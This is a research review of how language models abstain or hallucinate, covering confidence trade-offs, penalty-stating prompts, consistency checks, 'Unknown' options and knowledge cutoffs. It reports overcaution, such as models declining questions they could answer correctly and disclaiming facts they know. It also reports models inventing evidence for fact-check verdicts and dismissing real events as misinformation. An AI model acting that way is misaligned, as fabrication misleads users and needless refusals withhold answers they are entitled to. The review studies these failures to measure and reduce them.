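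Their unanswerable questions had no definite answer or came with a passage that lacked the necessary information, so the result doesn't directly apply to a forgotten birthday. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) tests a closer case, using questions about invented places such as "Capital of Norlandia?". One direction in the model's internal state separated invented names from real ones perfectly. But that direction slightly lowered the probability of a refusal, and a much stronger tendency to repeat the name mostly determined how the reply began.

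The language of a question can also change how readily a model declines to answer. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 791,060 facts about Arab culture, asking about each fact eight times in Arabic and eight times in English. Among the facts it didn't know, Llama 3.1 8B expressed ignorance on 51.5% in Arabic and 5.0% in English. All five models expressed ignorance more often in Arabic, so something besides their knowledge affects how readily they decline.

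### What removing errors costs

Yona and colleagues simulated what happens when the signal does control the answer and a developer can put the threshold anywhere. They used 25,000 artificial answers, a quarter of them wrong. They drew confidence scores for right answers from a distribution that leans high and for wrong answers from one that leans low, choosing the overlap to resemble published data from a real model. They then recalibrated the scores almost perfectly, leaving the overlap as the only problem. The AUROC was 0.71.

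The simulated model had to discard 52% of its right answers to cut errors from 25% to 5% of all questions. The table shows the share discarded at other levels of discrimination. Its first and last rows follow from arithmetic alone.

| AUROC | Right answers lost when errors fall from 25% to 5% |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (declining at random) | 80% |
| 0.71 | 52% |
| 0.85 | about 28% |
| 0.95 | under 5% |
| 1 | none |

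The exact shape of the distributions matters little. With bell-shaped scores, the three middle figures come to about 52%, 27% and 7%.

Out of 100 questions, the model with an AUROC of 0.71 starts with 75 right and 25 wrong answers. After declining 59 questions, it has 36 right and 5 wrong. It loses 39 right answers to prevent 20 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does about twice as much harm as a right one does good. About one in eight of the remaining 41 answers is still wrong. Requiring 95% of the given answers to be right is stricter than limiting errors to 5% of all questions. The same distributions imply that the model would have to discard about 97% of its right answers to meet that stricter requirement.

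This trade-off can be plotted as a curve, with errors per hundred questions on the horizontal axis and right answers kept on the vertical. A model that answers everything is at the top right, with 25 errors and 75 right answers. Raising the confidence threshold moves it left and down, gradually at first. Cutting errors from 25 to 20 loses about 3 right answers, because the least confident answers are mostly wrong. Cutting them to 15 loses about 7 more, to 10 about another 12, and to 5 about another 17. With perfect discrimination the curve would be a flat line at 75, and with none, a straight line down to zero. AUROC is the area under this curve when both axes run from 0 to 1.

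Much of the loss of right answers therefore comes from aiming for a large cut in errors. In the simulation, halving the errors loses only about 20% of the right answers, which many users would accept. With an AUROC of 0.85, the loss would be around 7%.

Real answers seem to follow the same pattern. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) tested a trained confidence estimate, with an AUROC of 0.88, on answers of which 81% were right. At a threshold of 0.5, filtering by this estimate cut errors from 19 to about 3 per hundred questions but discarded 24% of the right answers, which is roughly what the simulation predicts. Of the answers it kept, 95% were right. However, most of the questions asked about a passage supplied to the model, and answers recalled from memory may well be harder to judge.

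The curve also provides a test for any method meant to reduce hallucination. Suppose a new prompt brings the simulated model to 10 errors and 53 right answers. That point is on the old curve, so the developer could have reached it without the prompt by having the model withhold its least confident answers. If the prompt instead gives 10 errors and 65 right answers, the point is above the curve, and the model has become better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Yona and colleagues therefore ask researchers to publish whole curves and to compare methods at the same error rate.

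This test requires a signal that would be available in practice. Aijaz and colleagues simulate a filter that lets a question through only if a first sampled answer is correct. Checking that takes an answer key, which a working system doesn't have. They report that the filter cut Gemma 4 12B's hallucinations from 90.3% to 1.6% of questions in Arabic, while accuracy fell only from 8.5% to 6.9%. A confidence signal would have to be close to perfect to match this. The result measures how consistent the model's answers are, and it leaves open whether the model can recognise its own errors.

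### Is the limit fundamental?

Yona and colleagues argue that most progress on factual questions has come from models knowing more, rather than from models better recognising what they don't know. They conjecture that this will be hard to change, because models may be fundamentally unable to separate truths from errors perfectly. The conjecture is easy to defend because it concerns only perfect separation. A model that has read the same false date in many places will be as confident in it as in a true one, and introspection won't reveal the mistake. But the table shows that separation doesn't need to be perfect. At an AUROC of 0.95, the loss of accuracy would be nearly negligible, so the practical question is whether models are stuck at around 0.85.

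Yona and colleagues cite proofs that no computable model can learn or verify every truth, but these have little bearing on how well a model can sort ordinary questions into known and unknown. They also describe an experiment where models learned to confess deliberate violations of safety rules but not hallucinations. They take this as a sign that the models can't represent which of their answers are wrong. It could also mean that the models have such a signal but the training didn't teach them to use it, as with the ignored signals that Nguyen and colleagues found.

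Confident errors are better evidence. Simhi and colleagues first identified facts that three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters knew, meaning each model answered correctly six times out of six. The researchers then changed the surrounding prompt in mostly harmless ways. Llama 3.1 8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the Arctic fox when instructed to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". Across models and prompts, 3–14% of the answers about known facts became wrong. Under realistic prompts, the models gave 9–43% of their wrong answers with high certainty.

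No threshold on certainty can catch those errors without discarding many right answers. But multiplying the two ranges suggests that such errors affect at most about 6% of the facts a model knows, so they explain only part of the overlap in the simulation. Probes, which read the model's internal state instead of its certainty, did almost as well on the confident errors as on other hallucinations, while certainty-based methods did much worse on them. At least some of the information missing from the model's certainty was therefore present in its internal state.

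Published scores, including the 0.85, may already overstate how well models detect their own ignorance. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, trained a predictor to guess whether Llama 3 8B would answer a question correctly. Its only input was a summary of the question from a separate model, with nothing from inside Llama. That model has 22.7 million parameters, far too few to know many of the answers. The predictor's AUROC still ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six sets of questions.

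The question-only predictor could use the fact that Llama is better at some subjects than others, and that yes-or-no questions are easier to get right by luck. Access to Llama's internal state added only about 3 to 20 points, depending on the questions, the method and the size of the Llama model. On one dataset, a probe of the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.89, compared with 0.83 for the question-only predictor. On subjects that were not in the training data, the probe's score fell to 0.70 and the question-only predictor's to 0.58.

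A warning based on the question is still useful to users, since a model that declines questions because they are obscure does prevent errors. Aijaz and colleagues found that different models are largely ignorant of the same facts. If one model didn't know a fact, a model from another family didn't know it either in 76–99% of cases, which was 4 to 22 points better than assuming that the second model knew nothing. Such warnings become less useful when the kind of question changes. A probe that has mainly learned that the model often gets history questions wrong will do little to distinguish one history question from another.

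The main objection to the conjecture is that models hold more knowledge than they express. Simhi and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 that found correct information inside models whose answers were wrong. In their experiments, pushing a model's internal state towards the pattern typical of factual answers corrected 13–21% of errors on known trivia facts, but only 5–7% on unknown ones. Yona and colleagues reply that better probes would need a general representation of truth that covers even the rarest facts, and they doubt that one exists.

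Aijaz and colleagues' results support that doubt for rare facts. When a model didn't know a fact, all eight of its attempts missed the right answer 91–98% of the time. Calderon and colleagues found far more hidden knowledge, but they tested much larger models on Wikipedia facts, most of which the models had stored.

However, to decline well, a model only needs to detect that it lacks the answer, not have hidden knowledge of it, and Aijaz and colleagues' data on such detection count against the conjecture. A probe that read a model's internal state before it had written a word separated known from unknown facts with an AUROC of 0.95 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.92 for Gemma 4 12B and 0.89 for Gemma 4 31B. Question length alone reached at most 0.58 and popularity at most 0.60. But the researchers left out the facts that a model gets right only some of the time, which are the hardest to classify and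 the ones where a wrong refusal does the most harm. A question-only predictor like Seo and colleagues' would also be a tougher comparison than length or popularity. These figures are therefore surely higher than a working system would achieve, but they make a fixed ceiling at 0.85 look doubtful.

Newer models may already be better at detecting their own errors than the models of 2025. Yona and colleagues plot the results of 2025 models on a set of factual questions, and none combines high accuracy with few errors. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon might, with a hallucination rate of 4% and an accuracy of at most about 66%. Suppose its accuracy is close to 66% and, generously, that it would get 90% right if it answered everything. Its abstentions would then have removed nearly nine in ten of its errors and 27% of its right answers, which takes an AUROC of almost 0.9. If it would get only 79% right,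 like Claude Fable 5.2, the AUROC would have to be around 0.96. But 66% is only an upper limit, and if the true figure is closer to 30%, the model could reach the same 4% with a signal no better than those of 2025 models.

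## Prompts that warn of limits, permit "I don't know" or state the cost of an error

Anyone who uses a chatbot can add a line about limits to the prompt with almost no effort. Without such a line, models readily answer questions they should decline. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what PGGB stands for, and all three gave a confident wrong answer. Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which doesn't match the initials.

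### Three kinds of instruction

A prompt can warn the model that it is often wrong, for example with "You may not know obscure facts." This warning is some evidence about the model's general reliability, so it should lower the model's confidence in whatever it writes next.

Some prompts let the model decline to answer, as in "If you are not sure, say 'I don't know'." A multiple-choice question can do the same by listing "Unknown" among the options. Neither indicates how often the model errs.

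Stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt gives the model a confidence threshold for answering. Kalai and colleagues suggest the wording "correct answers receive 1 and incorrect answers receive −1", followed by advice to abstain when the chance of being right is below 50%.

None of these prompts gives the model a fact it lacked. Suppose a model is 90% sure of one answer and 60% sure of another. A warning may lower those figures to 80% and 45%, permission may make the model readier to decline the weaker answer, and a penalty of 3 for each error means it should decline any answer it is less than 75% sure of. In each case the model still ranks the first answer above the second, even if that ranking is wrong. Such instructions would therefore probably move a model along its existing trade-off between errors and right answers without improving that trade-off.

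An instruction could do better than that by warning about one kind of question, such as questions about little-known people. This can lower the model's confidence on those questions alone, which changes how it ranks questions by confidence. Nguyen and colleagues also found that models hold signals of ignorance that they fail to use, and an instruction might make their answers reflect those signals more. It might also make a reasoning model check its work for longer. We can only find out by experiment whether any of this happens.

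Of these three kinds of prompt, the one that states the penalty for an error gives the model the most information. OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues point out that this is only a ranking. It doesn't specify whether a wrong answer is slightly worse than no answer or a hundred times worse.

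A developer can tell the model that errors lose points or that declining to answer earns partial credit. A 3-point penalty for an error is equivalent to 75% credit for "I don't know", since both set the confidence threshold for answering at 75%. Kalai and colleagues used the partial-credit wording in their experiment because it makes the incentive simpler, and a small side test suggested that the penalty wording works about as well.

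### Stating the penalty on SimpleQA

In February 2026 the researchers put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, although the documentation for their code, *Reproducing the experiments*, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5. One question asks which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. The models answered each question without a scoring rule and with stated rules that set the penalty for a wrong answer at 0, 1, 3 or 9. The researchers collected two answers per question in every condition and averaged the results.

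The published figures are accuracy and net score, and subtracting the net score from accuracy gives the percentage of wrong answers. With no rule, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 49% and a net score of 5, so it got 44% wrong and declined the other 7%. The derived figures in the table can be off by a point because the published scores are rounded.

| Model | Right / wrong / declined, no rule | Net score, no rule | Net score, penalty of 1 stated | Wrong answers, penalty of 1 stated |
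|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 / 1 | 43 | 46 | at most about 25 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 / 7 | 5 | 18 | at most about 32 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 / 4 | 2 | 22 | at most about 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 / 33 | 7 | 14 | at most about 32 |

The last column assumes that a model doesn't get more questions right when it declines some than when it guesses on all of them. GPT-5 got 50% right when told to guess on every question, so a net score of 18 means it got at most 32% wrong. On this assumption, stating the penalty cut GPT-5's errors by at least 12 points and Grok 4's by at least 20, while Gemini's gain is small.

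The limit doesn't help for Opus 4.5, because it is higher than the 30% of questions the model got wrong with no rule. But *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai, reports that all four models abstained more once they were offered partial credit for abstaining. If Opus already abstained more at a penalty of 1, it declined more than 33% of the questions, and its net score of 14 means it got less than 27% wrong.

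Random abstention can't explain these gains. All four models started with more right answers than wrong ones, so declining questions at random would have removed mostly right answers and lowered the net score. The rule must have made the models decline questions they were more likely to get wrong. This is evidence that a sentence in the prompt can make a model use information it has about its own accuracy.

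However, a user deciding whether to add such a line can't tell from the net score how many right answers would be lost. GPT-5's score of 18 could mean 47% right and 29% wrong, in which case the rule lost almost no right answers, or 38% right and 20% wrong, in which case it lost 11 per hundred questions.

At higher penalties the models declined still more often, with one exception among all the cases, so they do respond to the number in the prompt, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than answering "I don't know" every time. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the given answers were right. A model that estimated its chances well and followed the rule would get much more than 75% of its answers right, because it would answer only when it was at least 75% sure and would usually be surer than that. The models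 therefore either overrated their chances or ignored the rule on many questions. The scores don't show which, and the two problems would need different remedies.

### Telling a model to guess

Even when the penalty for errors is zero, the prompt instructs the model to make its best guess when unsure and states that only correct answers earn credit. This changed accuracy by at most one percentage point for Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, because they had rarely declined to answer without it. Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46%.

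Opus declined 33 of every 100 questions when it had no rule. If it answered nearly all of them when told to guess, and its other answers stayed the same, it got about 9 of the 33 right, or 27%, compared with 55% of the questions it had chosen to answer. Its usual caution therefore prevents up to 24 wrong answers per 100 questions but also leads to about 9 over-refusals, where it would have answered correctly. That tradeoff is good for most purposes.

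Kalai and colleagues give complete counts for new runs of OpenAI's two small models. Both models declined to answer somewhat more often in these runs than in the earlier published figures.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no rule | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, no rule | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
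| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

One instruction cut the share of questions GPT-5-mini declined from almost two thirds to almost none. The extra answers were right about 9% of the time, compared with 43% for those it gave by default. Its default refusals therefore lose about 6 right answers per hundred questions and prevent 56 wrong ones. If its confidence scores follow a bell curve, separating right from wrong answers this well requires an AUROC of about 0.81, which is within the range Yona and colleagues found for models of that period.

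The counts also show that GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors than o4-mini almost entirely because it declines questions it would otherwise get wrong. When both models are told to guess, they get nearly the same share right, 21.8% for GPT-5-mini and 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini already declined such questions without a rule in the prompt, and stopped doing so when instructed to guess.

Kalai and colleagues favour open rubrics, which state the scoring rule in the question, mainly because they change how models rank. On plain questions, o4-mini beats GPT-5-mini on accuracy by almost five points because GPT-5-mini often declines to answer. When the questions state that declining earns nothing, GPT-5-mini guesses and scores higher than o4-mini. A company could then train a model to be cautious without losing its place on a leaderboard, provided the model guesses when told that declining earns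 nothing. The researchers concede that ordinary users rarely state a confidence threshold, so an open-rubric score is a less direct guide to how a model behaves in everyday use.

### Asking twice

The same experiment included a consistency check, which doesn't depend on the model obeying a rule. The model answers the question twice, independently, then judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, the user gets the first answer. Otherwise, the user gets "I don't know". DeepSeek's three birthdays for Adam Kalai would have failed this check. The next table shows the check's effect when the prompt states no scoring rule.

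| Model | Right / wrong / declined, no check | Right / wrong / declined, with check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 / 1 | 61 / 9 / 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 / 7 | 42 / 14 / 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 / 4 | 36 / 15 / 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 / 33 | 34 / 20 / 46 |

With the check, GPT-5 declined another 37 questions per hundred. Its errors fell from 44% to 14%, and its accuracy fell from 49% to 42%. If it had declined those 37 at random from the questions it had been answering, it would have lost about 19 right answers and avoided 18 wrong ones. Instead, it lost 7 right answers and avoided 30 wrong ones. Grok lost 13 and avoided 32, Gemini lost 10 and avoided 19, and Opus lost 3 and avoided 10. Opus had less room to improve because it was already declining a third of the questions.

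These net scores, at a penalty of 1, compare the check with the stated penalty to show how much of the available signal the instruction leaves unused.

| Model | Neither | Stated penalty only | Check only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 | 52 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 | 28 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 | 21 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

The check clearly beats the instruction for Gemini and GPT-5, and the two perform about equally for Grok and Opus. Stating the penalty as well as using the check adds only 2 to 5 points, so the check, a simple mechanical procedure, can achieve most of what the instruction does.

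The gap widens when errors are penalized more heavily. Rescored at a penalty of 3, Gemini's checked answers earn about 34 points, although the prompt never mentioned a penalty. When the prompt stated that penalty but the answers weren't checked, Gemini scored below zero. Its two answers disagreed where it was likely to be wrong, so it evidently had a usable signal, but stating the penalty didn't make it use that signal. At the same penalty, GPT-5's checked answers score about 0, Grok's about −9 and Opus's about −26, so checking doesn't give every model a positive score.

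The check doesn't catch every error either. A model that gives the same wrong date twice passes, which presumably explains most of the 14% that GPT-5 still got wrong. After the check, 87% of the answers Gemini gave were right, the best of the four but still short of the 90% required under a penalty of 9. The check also takes three calls to the model for each question instead of one.

Kalai and colleagues also included the check because it lowers every model's accuracy under ordinary scoring, by 3 to 13 points, which gives a company that competes on accuracy a reason to leave it out. With stated rules, the check improved the score at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is partly due to a change of procedure. Declining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so the model instead picked the better of its two answers. This raised accuracy by only a point or two, but that is enough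 to support their argument that, under open rubrics, a company would no longer be penalized for adopting such a method.

### A cautious prompt for questions about pictures

The SimpleQA experiment varied the penalty for an error but didn't test a general warning. *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested one on models that answer questions about pictures. It defines a hallucination as content that doesn't fit the image. Its test, HumbleBench, has 22,831 questions about objects, their attributes and their relations. Each question has five options. The last is "None of the above", which is correct for about 15% of the questions.

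The study tested 27 models and ran 20 of them, all open-source and mostly with 3 to 12 billion parameters, a second time with a cautious prompt. The prompt told the model to "be highly cautious", reminded it that plausible options are not necessarily correct, and asked it to choose "None of the above" whenever it was uncertain or the picture didn't clearly support an option.

The models became more cautious. On average, they chose "None of the above" for 15.0% of the questions instead of 8.2%. They chose it more often both when it was right (37% of those questions, up from 26%) and when it was wrong (11%, up from 5%). Overall accuracy fell from 64.7% to 60.6%.

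To find out whether the models had become better at spotting unsupported options or merely readier to reject them, Tong and colleagues computed a measure from signal detection theory,

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *H* is the share of questions on which the model rightly chooses "None of the above", *F* is the share of the other questions on which it wrongly does so, and *z* converts each share into a distance on the bell curve. A model that just becomes readier to reject options raises both *H* and *F*, and *d′* stays where it was. The average went from 1.15 to 1.02. For bell-shaped scores that corresponds to a fall in AUROC from about 0.79 to 0.76. So the prompt moved the threshold, and discrimination got slightly worse if it changed at all.

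If we treat "None of the above" as an abstention, we can compare their figures for individual models with abstaining at random. The most accurate of the 20, GLM-4.1V-Thinking, chose that option on 87 more questions per thousand under the cautious prompt, losing 63 correct answers and avoiding 24 wrong ones. Abstaining at random would have lost about 65 and avoided 22, so its added caution was barely better than chance. Qwen2.5-VL did better, losing 26 correct answers and avoiding 33 wrong ones, where chance would have given 43 and 16.

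Three models account for four fifths of the average four-point loss. DeepSeek-VL2 fell from 62% to 35%, Molmo-D from 67% to 40% and Cambrian from 56% to 45%, while the other 17 lost about one point on average. DeepSeek-VL2 and Molmo-D also lost much of their accuracy when the researchers only shuffled the options, so they seem to be sensitive to any change to the question. Without all three, the prompt looks nearly harmless but no more useful, since the average *d′* of the rest still fell by about 0.06. One model, Ovis-2, improved markedly, gaining six points of accuracy, probably because the prompt stopped it from habitually picking the last option.

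The cautious prompt didn't help these models, but they are small, and looking for evidence in a picture is a different task from recalling a date. Tong and colleagues didn't try the prompt on the large models, which also had plenty of room to improve. Without it, even Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "None of the above" on only about half of the questions where it was right. Five human volunteers scored 67.5% on a small sample, although the best models beat them at recognising what was in the picture.

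### Offering "Unknown" as an answer

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested permission without a warning in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite six sets of questions, with and without "Unknown" as an extra option. Two sets were logic puzzles that asked whether a conclusion was true or false given some premises. The other four were ordinary multiple-choice tests with four options, with 500 questions from each. The table shows averages across the three models, with wrong answers calculated from the other published figures.

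| Questions | Right, without → with "Unknown" | Wrong, without → with "Unknown" | Chose "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True/false logic puzzles | 79.4% → 59.5% | 20.6% → 6.0% | 34.5% |
| LogiQA (logical reasoning) | 64.6% → 62.5% | 35.4% → 32.0% | 5.5% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 85.1% → 84.8% | 14.9% → 13.3% | 1.9% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 91.4% → 88.9% | 8.6% → 9.7% | 1.4% |
| ARC (school science) | 97.0% → 96.9% | 3.0% → 2.6% | 0.5% |

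On the logic puzzles, adding the "Unknown" option led to 20 fewer right answers and about 15 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. Ling and colleagues call this abstention inflation and argue that much of it has nothing to do with real uncertainty. When they removed the option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had previously declined, compared with 50% for random guessing. A separate classifier judged that the models' written reasoning had already reached the right answer in 41% of the cases where they chose "Unknown", and a wrong answer in 37%.

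The researchers have shown that letting models answer "Unknown" can lose correct answers, but their interpretation goes too far. The models' 66% accuracy on the questions they had declined is what a model would score if it knew about a third of the answers and tossed a coin for the rest. The models also chose sensibly, to some degree, which questions to decline, since about 91% of the answers they did give when "Unknown" was available were right. Declining a question with a 66% chance of success is a mistake if a wrong answer loses as much as a right one earns, but correct if it loses three times as much. Overall, offering "Unknown" is worthwhile once a wrong answer does about 1.4 times as much harm as a right one does good, and nobody had told the models the penalty for a wrong answer.

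The puzzles also make "Unknown" ambiguous. In both collections, some conclusions can be neither proved nor disproved from the premises, so "Unknown" is the right answer. Ling and colleagues left those puzzles out of the main test, but the models had no way to detect this. When asked why they had chosen "Unknown", the models gave the question as the reason over 94% of the time and hardly ever their own ability. Ling and colleagues take this as a failure of introspection. It could equally mean that the models had wrongly inferred that the premises didn't settle the conclusion, which would be an ordinary logical error rather than an abstention.

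The multiple-choice rows are more relevant to questions of fact, and permission to say "I don't know" had very little effect there. On MMLU, the models said it on fewer than 2% of the questions, and errors fell by about 1.5 percentage points with almost no loss of accuracy. On the medical questions, errors didn't fall at all. Differences this small on 500 questions may be chance, so the result is best treated as null. If a model is wrong on 15% of the questions but admits doubt on only 2%, lack of permission is not the only reason it rarely admits doubt.

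Permission combined with a firm instruction can have a stronger effect. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested an instruction to abstain on 50 questions, some of which lacked the evidence needed for an answer. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never answered when they should have abstained, but they declined 10% of the answerable questions. With only 50 questions across five categories, that 10% may well be a single question. The paper also counts correct abstentions as accurate, which this report does not. A second test had 100 questions that all called for abstention, so a model could earn a perfect score by declining everything. Both tests concern evidence missing from the prompt, not from the model's memory.

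### How much the wording matters

Ling and colleagues found that the exact word for declining hardly mattered as long as the models had a third option next to "true" and "false". "Indeterminate" and "I don't know" had nearly the same effect as "Unknown". So did "Triangular" and "Cerulean", even though the models had to infer that these were ways to decline. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

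On medical questions, *CLEAR* (2026) offered 17 models three ways to avoid picking a listed answer: "None of the above", which rejects the options; "I don't know", which admits ignorance; and "I need assistance", which asks for help. Reasoning step by step improved abstention in most of the models, and by more than it improved accuracy. Asking for reasoning may improve abstention more than another reminder to be careful, at least on questions where working through the options helps.

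The effects of whole instructions are much harder to predict than those of single words. Tong and colleagues replaced every picture with random noise, so that "None of the above" was the only defensible choice, and the 20 open-source models chose it 54% of the time on average. Telling the models to rely strictly on what they could see raised the average to 66%, but InternVL3 rose from 38% to 89% while DeepSeek-VL2 fell from 71% to 6%. A line about accuracy can even stop a model from giving a fact it has learned, as happened with Simhi and colleagues' question about Greenland's national animal. Larger models are probably more consistent, but a developer who borrows a cautious prompt still has to test it on the model they are using.

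## Knowledge cutoffs, recent events and fake-news detection

A knowledge cutoff is the only limit a prompt can state exactly. After a warning about obscure facts, the model must still determine which facts are obscure, whereas "your training data end in September 2024, and today is 3 January 2026" rules out any knowledge of the past 15 months. Stating the cutoff should help most with questions about the news, where the relevant facts may be only hours old.

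### Real, fake or too early to tell

In fake-news detection, a model reads a claim and labels it real or fake. Some versions add a third label that lets the model abstain. The prompt in *FACT-AUDIT* (2025), for instance, offers "Factual", "Non-Factual" and "Not Enough Information". Without the third label, a model that has never read about an event has to guess.

Ignorance can lead a model to accept a plausible falsehood. *CANDY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a test with 20,435 Chinese news claims, gives the example of a rumour that a butcher in Jilin Province had killed 12 people over a land dispute. A model replied that this was not a rumour, and cited a police report and the local government's confirmation of the number of victims. The police had found no such case.

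The opposite error is to reject a true event that happened after the cutoff. In January 2026 the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and hours later the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. According to the Columbia Journalism Review article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), ChatGPT, whose model had a cutoff of September 2024, answered "That didn't happen". The AI search engine Perplexity replied that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025" and attributed any contrary reports to misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Perplexity's answer included the date its information ran to, but still dismissed an event after that date.

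The cutoff doesn't fully explain these answers. Two days after the raid, journalists at the Tow Center, a research centre at Columbia University, put the same question to ChatGPT, which this time searched the web and answered correctly. CJR therefore blames inconsistent decisions about when to search. Gary Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, adds that Claude and Google answered the question correctly. A chatbot that skips the search has in effect failed to detect that the question is outside its knowledge.

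*RealFactBench* (2025) measured the drop in accuracy on a larger scale. GPT-4o judged 70% of claims from before 2024 correctly but only 49% of claims from 2025, after its cutoff, though the newer claims may also have been harder. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), which also includes claims from after the models' cutoffs, reports that in many cases models refused to classify a claim or got it wrong.

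Which error is more common depends on the model and the claims. In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025), GPT and GLM models judged true claims more accurately than false ones. The paper's explanation is that training data are more likely to contain the true claims. Training data can't help with an event after the cutoff, because they contain neither the truth nor the rumour. In August 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that multiple models still gave it misinformation about fake content and false claims, even after it had published articles on them.

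### Invented evidence

A model that gets a claim wrong often invents support for its verdict, as in the Jilin case. Guo and colleagues had eleven models explain 2,000 verdicts each, and annotators compared the explanations with the evidence that professional fact-checkers had published. They found flaws in 4,891 of the 22,000 explanations. The model made up evidence in 1,703 of these and contradicted real-world facts in another 1,340. Both categories include only explanations written in a definitive tone, so both count as hallucinations, and together they make up 62% of the flawed ones. Only 451 were flawed because they were too restrained to be useful.

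Models supported a correct verdict with invented evidence 132 times, so a detector's accuracy doesn't measure how much it hallucinates. Most of the models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may invent less. *Is LLMs Hallucination Usable?* (2025) makes use of hallucination by having Llama 3 write both sound and unsound reasoning about news items to train a separate fake-news detector.

### Whether models know their own cutoff

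A developer who wants to state the cutoff in a prompt needs the right date, and the model is a poor source for it. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares developers' published cutoffs with the answers models give when asked. Claude 3 Opus's answer was 2021, but Anthropic gives August 2023. Claude Sonnet 4's answer was April 2024, nine months too early. Seven models from Anthropic, Cohere and AI21 Labs all gave dates earlier than their developers' dates. One likely reason is that people keep writing about any given month for years, so training data contain little about the last months before the cutoff.

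Developers' stated cutoff dates aren't fully reliable either. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may run up to a few months past the official date. Its knowledge can also end well before that date. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on American financial facts tied to specific dates, such as the inflation rate in June 2023. Llama 3.3 70B fell to chance on facts from after mid-2021, although Meta gives its cutoff as December 2023. A prompt with Meta's date would tell Llama it has two and a half years of knowledge that it mostly lacks, at least about finance.

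In a second version of each question, the model also had to state whether it knew the value or was guessing. The next table covers the facts that a model couldn't get right by repeating the previous month's figure. The boundary is the last quarter in which the model's accuracy was well above chance (about 27%).

| Model | Said "don't know", before boundary | Right on those | Said "don't know", after boundary | Right on those |
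|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46% | 75% | 100% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57% | 53% | 96% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 37% | 97% | 32% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% | 31% | 78% | 27% |

Qian and colleagues emphasise the first two columns. GPT-5 disclaimed nearly half of the facts from before its boundary, then chose the right value for three quarters of them. Even allowing for lucky guesses, it must have known the answer to about two thirds of the questions it disclaimed. If it had declined to answer all of those, it would have lost about 35 right answers per hundred questions to avoid about 12 wrong ones. A model that is right half the time would do better by declining at random, because it would lose on average only one right answer for each wrong one it avoided.

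The other two columns matter more for news, and their results are encouraging. GPT-5 disclaimed knowledge of all 231 facts from after its boundary, and two other models did so for at least 96%. So these models can recognise that a date is beyond their knowledge. However, each question named the month and offered a way to admit ignorance. A claim that US forces have captured Maduro contains no date, and a model that doesn't know today's date may treat it as being about a period it knows well.

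### Putting the date in the prompt

Vietnam's provincial reform is an unusually clean test of whether models use a date given in a question. On 1 July 2025 the country reduced its 63 provinces to 34, which changed thousands of addresses at once. Phan and Nguyen (2026) tested 67 models in *ViAdminShift* and found that at least 20 knew about the reform. But when asked which province an old address is in, without a date, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone at most 11% of the time and still answered from the old map. When the question included a date after the reform, the share of up-to-date answers rose to as much as 100%.

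Where the date appears also matters. In a follow-up with 80 addresses, Phan and Nguyen put today's date in the system prompt. With reasoning off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68–100% of their answers. The same date worked better in the question for most models. With reasoning on and an "as of" date at the start of the question, seven of eight models never gave the old province alone. The follow-up was small and the researchers ran each test once, but the differences are too large to be noise.

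These models had already learned the newer fact, and the date only prompted them to use it. Giving a model the date can't inform it of events that happened after training. Phan and Nguyen also cite a 2026 study by Wallat and colleagues that put both the date and the model's cutoff before questions about recent changes. The gains were mostly small, and it remains unclear whether the model became better at declining to answer.

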